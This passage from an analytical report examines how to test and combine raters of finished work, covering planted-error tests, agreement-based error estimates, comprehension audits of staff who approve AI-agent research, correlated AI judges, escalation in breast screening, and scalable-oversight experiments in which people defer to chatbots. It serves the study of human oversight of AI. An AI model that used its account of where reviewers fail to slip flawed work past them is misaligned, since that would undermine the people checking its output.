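A rater's standing in the field does not seem to be a good substitute for testing. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts agreed on who ranked highest, but the ranking was a poor guide to how people performed, which is another case of reliability without validity.

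Other studies mostly agree. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, employer and age made no clear difference to their performance, but those who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether experiments would succeed when repeated. They did no better in their own area than elsewhere, and perhaps slightly worse, because they were more optimistic about it.

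*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people with specialised training were better at judging whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those with little work experience, though years of experience had no significant effect. Confidence also predicted accuracy. Qualifications may have mattered here because they teach this narrow task, whereas a professorship is weak evidence that someone can forecast water temperatures on a reef.

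### Testing people who rate finished work

A rater can be well calibrated and still be poor at separating flawed work from sound work. Cooke describes two weather forecasters who each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, from 5 to 95 per cent. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 per cent of the days given 5 per cent, 15 per cent of those given 15 per cent, and so on. The second is badly calibrated, but it never rains when the forecast is below 50 per cent and always rains when it is above. Cooke uses the example to criticise a common way of scoring single forecasts, which gives the second forecaster the better score. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should also prefer the second, whose forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly.

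An organiser needs to measure each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The usual way is to mix work known to be flawed or sound into the normal queue without telling raters which items are tests. A precise estimate requires many test items. If a rater catches 7 of 10 flawed items, the 95 per cent interval for their true sensitivity runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. If they catch 70 of 100, it runs from about 60 to 78 per cent. Ten items can be enough to identify someone who isn't reading the work, but not to reliably distinguish a good rater from an average one.

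*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested raters with planted errors like those in the *BMJ*'s trials. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience watched and scored 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They counted 26 of these changes as valid planted errors in their analysis. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

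Participants disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. Sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to 1.34, which is high enough for a useful correction for error rates. Participants caught larger errors more often, finding 29 per cent of those off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four.

The researchers planted only errors that participants could check from the video alone. That was reasonable for a test of whether people examine AI scores critically, but it means that the 44 per cent figure doesn't apply to errors that require outside knowledge to detect. A biology video already contained one such error: its narrator said that DNA copies itself during the first phase of cell division, when it does so beforehand. The AI judge found the mistake, but all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their first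 round of scoring. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### Norming and written criteria

An organiser can also try to improve raters as well as select them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does both. Candidates for its expert panels first work through some cases the company has already scored and some ambiguous ones, so that it can see how carefully they reason. Senior experts then write criteria for judging AI answers about the news, and other experts apply them separately to the same answers. If these experts disagree too often, the company rewrites the criteria. Its target is 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance.

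On answers set aside for a final test, two experts who had not helped write the criteria had agreement scores of 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way it leaned. These scores are respectable for such contested questions. Rewriting criteria until people agree improves reliability, but Goldfarb and colleagues concede that expert consensus is not objective truth. A different panel might have settled on different criteria. The company had not yet validated its method for factual accuracy, which needs an extra step to identify and check each claim.

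Who writes the criteria makes a large difference, at least for AI judges. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that were hard to judge, often because the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each task before seeing the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the AI judges, picked the better answer 56 per cent of the time without criteria, 58 per cent with criteria it wrote itself, and 85 per cent with the criteria people wrote.

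In one task, a user asked for a program that converts every possible query from one database language into another. No program can do this for all cases, so the human criteria required the answer to acknowledge that limit. The model's criteria instead required particular software libraries, which led the model to prefer an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything. The human criteria identified what the judge needed to check, which many participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did not know.

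*RubricBench* didn't test human raters with these lists, and the gap may be smaller now that leading models have advanced. The result still suggests that an expert could help many less expert raters by writing down what to check. But the expert has to know the likely flaws in advance, because a checklist doesn't help with flaws it leaves out.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, as long as several raters judge the same items. Their method starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct and estimates each rater's error rates against those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to re-estimate how likely each item is to be flawed, giving more weight to raters who appear accurate. It repeats both estimates until they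 stop changing.

A simpler case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose three raters make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on flawed and sound work. Write a for a rater's accuracy and b for 2a − 1, so that b is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which works out as

2 × (share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = b₁ × b₂

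If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of items, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then b₁ squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so b₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for rater 2 and 70 per cent for rater 3. The only other assumption needed is that the raters do better than chance.

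The calculation fails when raters share a mistake. The two raters from the start of the report, who judged answers about drug interactions by their style, agreed on 90 of 100 answers, but each was right on only half. A pharmacologist who got every answer right would agree with each of them half the time. The product for the two stylistic raters would then be 0.8 and both products involving the pharmacologist would be zero, which is possible only if the pharmacologist's b is zero. The pharmacologist would therefore appear to be guessing, and the other two, if they are assumed to be equally good, would each appear to be right about 95 per cent of the time.

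The full method has the same weakness because its only evidence is the raters' verdicts. All 12 participants in the study by Dong and colleagues accepted the mistake about DNA, so any calculation based on their agreement would have counted them all as right. Even a few items with independently verified answers could have exposed the two stylistic raters. Without such items, the method is best suited to raters whose mistakes come from haste or inattention, since those mistakes are less likely to coincide.

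### Examining whether people understand what they approve

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing understanding directly. They focus on AI companies, where staff increasingly direct and approve research and code that AI agents produce, and so act as raters of work they did not do. The proposed examination resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, so they have no time to cram, and question them for perhaps 90 minutes. Participants may use software to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

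The proposal requires three levels of understanding. Participants need a thorough grasp of the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it. They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They need only the industry's normal level of knowledge about the inner workings of AI models, which nobody understands well. The team can divide this knowledge among its members, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

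The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to stop releasing any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has shown that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of a company's work would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if a twentieth would. This assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 in the first case.

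Bodkin and colleagues build on a 2026 position paper by Lin and colleagues, which proposes a minimum level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which human oversight becomes meaningless. Lin and colleagues suggest periodically testing people without AI help to see whether they are still above it, and having institutions step in when they are not. The idea is plausible, but the threshold has no agreed value. Comprehension audits instead rely on the auditors' judgement of what counts as adequate understanding, so the auditors are raters too, and someone would have to check whether they agree with each other.

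No company has used comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of about 22 audits, with non-binding results and a target of 90 per cent agreement between auditors. So far they have measured only a rough sign of attention, the number of comments human reviewers make per thousand lines of code in public AI software projects. By June 2026, the number for AI-assisted code was 36 per cent of the level in early 2024, before they could detect any use of AI. For code with no detected AI use, it was 46 per cent of that level. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers understand less, or that the code has fewer obvious faults.

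A well-run audit would identify people who approve work they don't understand, and who are probably unreliable, but it would not show that the others are reliable. Under the proposed grading rules, "errors of scientific judgment are not comprehension failures", so a team can explain exactly how it reached a conclusion, pass the audit and still be wrong.

### Whether scores carry over to work nobody can check

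Test questions have known answers, so they may be easier, or closer to what textbooks cover, than the unanswered questions that organisers most need help with. Colson and Cooke's tests cannot rule this out, because they used experts' performance on some test questions, called seed questions, to predict their performance on others. The true values of the quantities that the panels were asked to estimate seldom become known. Seed questions about the near future are a good compromise, since nobody knows the answers when the experts reply.

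Test scores reflect some expertise. In a study by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students for both calibration and informativeness on technical seed questions. Organisers can therefore use such scores to distinguish people with very different levels of knowledge, but they usually have to choose among people who are all qualified.

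*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a situation closer to a rater's. Participants took a quiz and judged whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies, so their judgements could later be checked. Overall quiz scores did not convincingly predict accuracy, though the estimate was imprecise. The questions on statistical concepts looked more promising than those on familiarity with research about research, and scores on a separate numeracy test were moderately correlated with accuracy. Education, publications and experience showed no relationship with accuracy. Testing raters on skills that the task clearly requires may therefore be more useful than testing their general knowledge of the field.

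A weak test can still be worth using. Suppose raters' sensitivity on real work averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an organiser keeps the tenth with the highest test scores. If test scores correlate at 0.7 with sensitivity on real work, the chosen raters will average about 62 per cent. If the correlation is 0.3, they will average about 55 per cent, which is a small gain but takes little effort to achieve.

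Using a test to choose raters is easier than using it to correct their verdicts, because only the ranking of raters has to carry over to the real work. Correcting a total requires the error rates themselves to carry over, and those depend heavily on which errors the work contains. In the coding experiment, the better programmers did better overall, so a test could have helped identify them, but a sensitivity measured on an easy task would have been badly wrong for a hard one.

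In an exploratory analysis, the replication study also found that more accurate participants were more likely to say that a research claim was outside their area of expertise. This sign of good judgement can be measured without an answer key.

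## Whether panels and escalation catch what one rater misses

If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right 78 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. With nine such raters, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. By Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, provided the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

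When most raters are wrong about an item, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. If each rater has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 22 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 10 per cent. Suppose raters are right 80 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70 per cent, which rises to 76 per cent with a panel of three and 80 per cent with a panel of nine. Adding more raters would help very little, because a large panel already gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong.

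In this example, the raters' errors are correlated because they tend to fail on the same items. If n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, the average of their verdicts is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Here ρ is about 0.19, so nine raters are worth about 3.6. If ρ were 0.4, nine would be worth 2.1, and even an enormous panel would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or 2.5.

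In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were checked against the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. Some items also divided the 100 people, so disagreeing with their majority wasn't always a clear mistake.

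Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were right 91 per cent of the time, far below the near-certainty expected if their errors were independent.

A split vote also indicates that a panel's verdict is less reliable. If three independent raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 93 per cent of the time, but a two-to-one verdict is right only 70 per cent of the time, no better than one rater alone. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers with the same accuracy have a 94 per cent chance of producing a correct majority. If the vote is eight to six, the chance that the majority is correct falls to about 85 per cent.

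Majority voting is also a poor way to search for flaws. Suppose each of three independent raters has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, roughly the rate in the *BMJ*'s experiments with peer reviewers. A majority finds it 22 per cent of the time, but at least one rater finds it 66 per cent of the time. However, acting on any single warning increases false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound work, the three together will flag 27 per cent of it. Somebody then has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

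### What structured discussion adds

In a discussion, a rater who has found a flaw can show it to the others, which a vote doesn't allow. But discussion can also make people repeat each other's mistakes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation among the causes of correlated votes, along with shared sources of information and strategic voting.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to let experts share information without this pressure to conform. They answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers over one or more rounds.

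The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a more recent version. Each participant privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. The group compares and discusses these figures, then participants privately revise their own, without having to agree, and the organisers average the results. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to score emerging issues in biotechnology. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds and used discussion partly to make sure participants understood terms in the same way.

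In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the study of the Great Barrier Reef, group averages almost always beat individual estimates, and discussion and revision improved both. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups have accurately predicted which research findings will replicate, and proposes that journals use a similar process with referees. Its authors helped develop the protocol, and accurate predictions alone don't show how much of the accuracy came from discussion rather than averaging.

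Discussion should help most when one member knows something the others can check. In the study by Dong and colleagues, 12 participants all accepted a mistaken account of when DNA copies itself. Discussion would probably not have helped them, since none had a correction to share.

### When to pass a case to an expert

Organisers can also send only some cases to more expert raters. They might choose cases where the first raters disagree, a rater reports low confidence, or a mistake would be serious, or they might pick cases at random.

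Several AI benchmarks send cases to another reviewer when raters disagree. For *ReportLogic* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of AI research reports, and a researcher with a PhD decided cases in which all three gave different verdicts or the disagreement revealed real ambiguity. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, sent a case to a senior reviewer when two ratings differed by at least two points or two people disagreed about whether a solution was valid. The senior reviewer could keep the original annotation, accept the revision or rewrite it.

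*CEI* (2026), which tests whether models understand what speakers imply, had experts review cases in which three annotators each chose a different emotion, to distinguish errors from real ambiguity. The researchers wanted to preserve legitimate disagreement rather than force a single answer.

Escalating cases whenever raters disagree can also use up experts' time on trivial differences. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two oncologists independently reviewed each case to supply reference answers for an AI evaluation, and a senior haematologist reviewed their disagreements. The oncologists agreed directly on 65 per cent of cases, and their kappa fell from 0.69 on the simplest cases to 0.57 on the most complex. Of the cases that went to the haematologist, 76 per cent involved equivalent answers or clinically insignificant differences, and 8 per cent involved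 clinically significant ones. The researchers excluded 6 per cent of all cases, which may have removed some of the hardest from the test.

Panel size matters here too. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time almost always produce a correct majority, yet in 61 per cent of cases at least two vote on each side. Escalating all these cases would send most of the work to experts for little benefit.

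According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, more confident people are no more accurate on average, but a person's confidence in a particular judgement may still help indicate whether that judgement is right. It therefore seems better to escalate cases where a rater is less confident than usual than to escalate everything from cautious raters and nothing from confident ones.

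### What escalation misses

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI outputs are flawed. First-tier raters escalate 60 of the flawed outputs and 180 of the sound ones, and pass the rest. Experts catch 80 per cent of the flawed work they see, so they catch 48 and miss 12. The other 40 flawed outputs never reach them, so 52 pass. If the experts had reviewed everything, only 20 flawed outputs would have passed, but they would have read 1,000 outputs instead of 240.

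Most of the missed flaws are therefore ones the experts never saw, and 40 flawed outputs would pass even if the experts were perfect. If three independent first-tier raters read each output and any one of them could escalate it, the experts would see about 94 of the flawed outputs and 439 of the sound ones. About 25 flawed outputs would then pass, but the experts would have to do more than twice as many reviews.

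These figures hold only if experts would catch the flaws nobody escalated as reliably as the escalated ones. A flaw that raises no doubts in the first tier may be harder for experts to catch too, so more than 20 flaws might remain even if experts reviewed everything.

Whether an expert review is worth its cost depends on how likely the output is to be flawed. An organiser should escalate when

probability of a flaw × probability that the expert catches it × cost of a missed flaw > cost of the review

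If a review costs $50 and a missed flaw costs $1,000, experts who catch 80 per cent of flaws are worth using whenever the probability of a flaw exceeds 6.25 per cent. That probability is 25 per cent among the escalated outputs, so each review prevents an expected loss of $200. It is 5.3 per cent among the others, so a review would prevent an expected loss of only $42. But if a missed flaw cost $2,000, it would be worth sending everything to the experts. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses versions of the jury theorem with a similar trade-off between jurors' salaries and the cost of wrong decisions.

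### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening has used panels and escalation on a large scale, and cancers that appear later reveal some of the mistakes. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram and a third to settle any disagreement. American programmes normally use one reader. Second readers who don't know the first reader's verdict recall more women and find more cancers than those who do, which supports keeping the first two judgements independent.

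*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured the benefit of a second reader in 99,013 screenings. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers. About 13 per cent of the added recalls revealed cancer, compared with 21 per cent of the first readers'.

The choice of second reader also matters. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with a consensus discussion raised sensitivity from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and as second readers they found 25 of the 37 additional cancers.

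*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports on 487,118 women screened in Norway. Two radiologists scored each mammogram independently, and every case that either considered suspicious went to a consensus discussion. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of them (23 per cent) only one radiologist had seen anything suspicious. Another 911 cancers appeared within two years of a screening that had not found them. In 735 of these cases, neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious, so no discussion took place. Another 117 were discussed and dismissed.

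Many of the 735 cancers were probably not visible at screening. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which experts could see 20 to 25 per cent of such cancers on earlier mammograms, which would be roughly 150 to 180 here. Each radiologist missed about 13 per cent of the detected cancers that the other flagged. If their mistakes were independent, each would also have missed about 13 per cent of the cancers that the other overlooked, and only about 50 would have got past both. The comparison is rough, because reviewers who know that a cancer appeared look harder for it, but it suggests that a cancer one radiologist missed was often hard for the other to see as well.

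### Trials that use AI to route mammograms

Software can choose cases for extra review even if no radiologist has doubts about them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group and 93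 in the other, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI. The difference in cancers between screenings could easily be chance, but the trial is good evidence that one reader is enough for most mammograms when software selects them. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the higher sensitivity came from better routing.

Other systems use AI to reopen cases that people have passed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. A similar trigger in the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, sent 1,345 cases to extra arbitration. Readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had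 cancer, which works out to about 122 extra reviews for each cancer found.

Arbiters can also reject a correct warning. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used records from 45,602 women at two British centres to test what would happen if AI replaced the second reader. Pairs of human readers arbitrated the cases that needed it. The results include all cancers found over more than three years, many of which no reader could have seen at the first screening.

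| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Arbitration removed many false alarms but also nearly all of the AI's advantage in sensitivity. The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer, and 80 of these cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round. Warren and colleagues could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the cases. In 36, the AI had not marked the right place, so the arbiters had reason to doubt it. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, but the expert arbiters didn't recognise that it was right.

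### Whether raters notice their own ignorance

Escalation triggered by low confidence works only if raters notice when they don't know enough. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, tested this with questions about humour, grammar and logic. People in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that the same lack of skill that led these people to answer incorrectly also prevented them from recognising their mistakes.

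Critics reply that the pattern can arise without any difference in self-insight. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile, whatever their skill. The bottom quarter will then overestimate themselves by about 48 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 28. Regression to the mean exaggerates the pattern, since some people with very low scores had a bad day and are better than their scores suggest. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that someone near the bottom of a bounded scale has much more room to overestimate than to underestimate.

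*Skill and self-knowledge* removed part of the statistical problem by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated their rank more (skill and error had a correlation of −0.57), but differences in self-insight explained almost none of this. The result is evidence against the dual-burden explanation, but not against the finding that low scorers overestimate themselves.

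*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* argues that regression can't explain everything, citing two of the original experiments and later research. In one of those experiments, which is especially relevant to raters, students who were poor at grammar were also less accurate when they graded other people's grammar tests. This finding doesn't depend on how the students rated themselves.

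Weak raters' tendency to overestimate themselves is a problem for escalation, whatever causes it. If skilled and unskilled raters describe their ability in similar terms, an organiser can't use those descriptions to tell who needs help. Doubt about particular items would be more useful, but weak raters may have less of it where it matters. Sinkavich found in 1995 that students who did badly on an exam were worse at telling which of their answers were right. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a silent defect were confident that the program was correct. In the replication study, more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise, so the raters who escalate most readily may be those who need it least.

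### What random checks can repair

An organiser can have experts check a random sample of the work that nobody escalated. In the worked example, 40 of the 760 unescalated outputs are flawed. A 10 per cent sample contains 76 outputs, about four of them flawed, and the experts catch about three. Checking the sample therefore reduces the number of flawed outputs that pass only from 52 to about 49.

The sample's main use is to estimate how much the first tier misses. If experts find flaws in 4.2 per cent of the sample and are known to catch 80 per cent of flaws, about 5.3 per cent of the unescalated outputs are flawed, or 40 in total. With only 76 outputs in the sample, this estimate would typically be off by about 20 flawed outputs. Combining results from several batches gives a more precise estimate, as long as the raters and the work stay much the same.

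In *OMIBench*, senior reviewers re-examined 5 per cent of the annotated or changed items each week without knowing who had made the original annotations. The samples covered different problem types, difficulty levels and sources. In the example batch, 5 per cent of the unescalated work is 38 outputs. Experts checking that many would have about a one in five chance of finding no flaws, so a single clean sample would mean little.

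*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for AI used in recruitment, escalated only some items after one expert had reviewed every item. Separately from escalation, the team spot-checked 1,250 records and had two people independently annotate 760. A second independent opinion gives better evidence than asking a senior reviewer whether an existing verdict looks reasonable, because the reviewer might just accept it.

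Random checks can also show raters which flaws they missed. An organiser can then change the triggers for escalation, for instance by escalating every answer about drug doses if the sample reveals errors there. But if the experts make the same mistake as the first tier, the checks will miss it too, and the estimate of missed flaws will be too low.

### When nobody stands above the experts

Doctors can compare arbiters' decisions with the cancers that appear later, but engineers can't wait for a major earthquake to test an estimate of the danger to a nuclear plant. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazards in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results, partly because their experts disagreed. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) responded in the 1990s with a four-level procedure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation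 Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes the current version.

- Level 1: a small team evaluates the existing data and models and builds its own model of the hazard, while at least two independent reviewers follow the work.
- Level 2: the team also consults outside experts and revises a preliminary model after feedback.
- Level 3: a larger team holds at least three workshops, at which supporters of competing models defend them, and ideally has five reviewers.
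- Level 4: several experts or small teams each build their own model, and a facilitator combines the results, often with equal weights.

The organisation that pays for the study chooses the level at the start, preferably with the regulator's advice. It considers the safety risks, the complexity and uncertainty of the science, public concern and the available time and money. Choosing a more demanding process therefore doesn't depend on a rater noticing a gap in their own knowledge. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, operators of American nuclear plants reassessed their earthquake hazards using Level 3 studies. The regulator treats Levels 3 and 4 as giving equal assurance, so the extra cost of Level 4 is often hard to justify.

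The reviewers give feedback during the study, when the team can still correct an omission without starting again. To keep experts from becoming attached to an early answer, analysts can show preliminary results only relative to a baseline, so experts see which assumptions matter without seeing the actual level of danger. Experts must give technical reasons for including or rejecting a model, and they may not give an indefensible model a small weight just to include every opinion.

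None of this shows that the final estimate is right. According to the guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible interpretations, and if such a test existed, the study would be unnecessary. The reviewers instead certify that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its decisions, and the regulator can still reject the result. This is a reasonable way to catch omissions and unsupported claims, but the team and its reviewers may share a mistaken assumption about how earthquakes work. Under the guidelines, experts should revisit a study if new evidence contradicts it, such as the discovery of an unknown fault or an earthquake larger than anticipated.

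## Whether help from AI makes raters more accurate or more deferential

An organiser who can't find raters with more expertise can give the existing ones an AI system to consult. Suppose a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time starts using a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the rater's accuracy rises to 90 per cent. The system's explanations may have helped the rater see their mistakes, or the rater may have deferred to the system and copied its answers. Copying works well if the job is to answer questions, but a rater who copies the system when the job is to check it catches none of its errors.

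### The first experiment with a chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts work with a model that knows things they don't. One group answered four-option exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with an Anthropic language model much weaker than current ones.

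| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. On exam questions, participants found it useful to ask about each answer option in a separate conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked it for a quotation and looked for the quotation in the text.

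The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but excluded one from each group, because those two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help and so hardly counted as non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when people supervise a model on unsolved problems. The chatbot raised participants' average confidence on exam questions from 54 to 80 per cent, slightly above their accuracy, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

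### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed these conversations and suggested that participants may have done well on the exam questions without evaluating any of the chatbot's claims, by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the result. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57 per cent, as the participants did alone. If they copy the chatbot instead of guessing, and it is right on 57 per cent of those questions too, they will score

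0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which is what people with the chatbot scored. The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the chatbot does equally well on the questions they don't.

Participants sent fewer messages before right answers (4.5 on average) than before wrong ones (5.6), and they did best when they didn't consult the chatbot. This pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that questioning the chatbot was useless, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. The story questions showed no such pattern. Participants could check quotations against the text of the stories, so the gain on those questions is better evidence that a chatbot can inform people.

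Once a model correctly answers every question the rater knows the answer to, a rater using the answer-or-defer strategy catches none of the model's mistakes, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the model alone.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult two-option questions with a language model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69 per cent.

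For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers and gave them more time. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75 per cent. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

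Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it, so after hours of research they were no more accurate than if they had copied every answer from GPT-4. They moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, which suggests that they weren't copying blindly. But their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong.

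Some participants explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One, who struggled to understand a legal question, said they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but weak evidence if the participant would probably have missed one anyway.

Suppose a rater starts out 75 per cent sure of the AI's answers, and research turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. A rater who finds no contradiction should become 82 per cent sure, and one who finds a contradiction should drop to 43 per cent. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 to 66 per cent. The participants' average rose, so they must have given too much weight to finding no contradiction, or to facts that fitted the answer without supporting it.

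Better guidance might have helped. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

### Which kinds of help raters follow too readily

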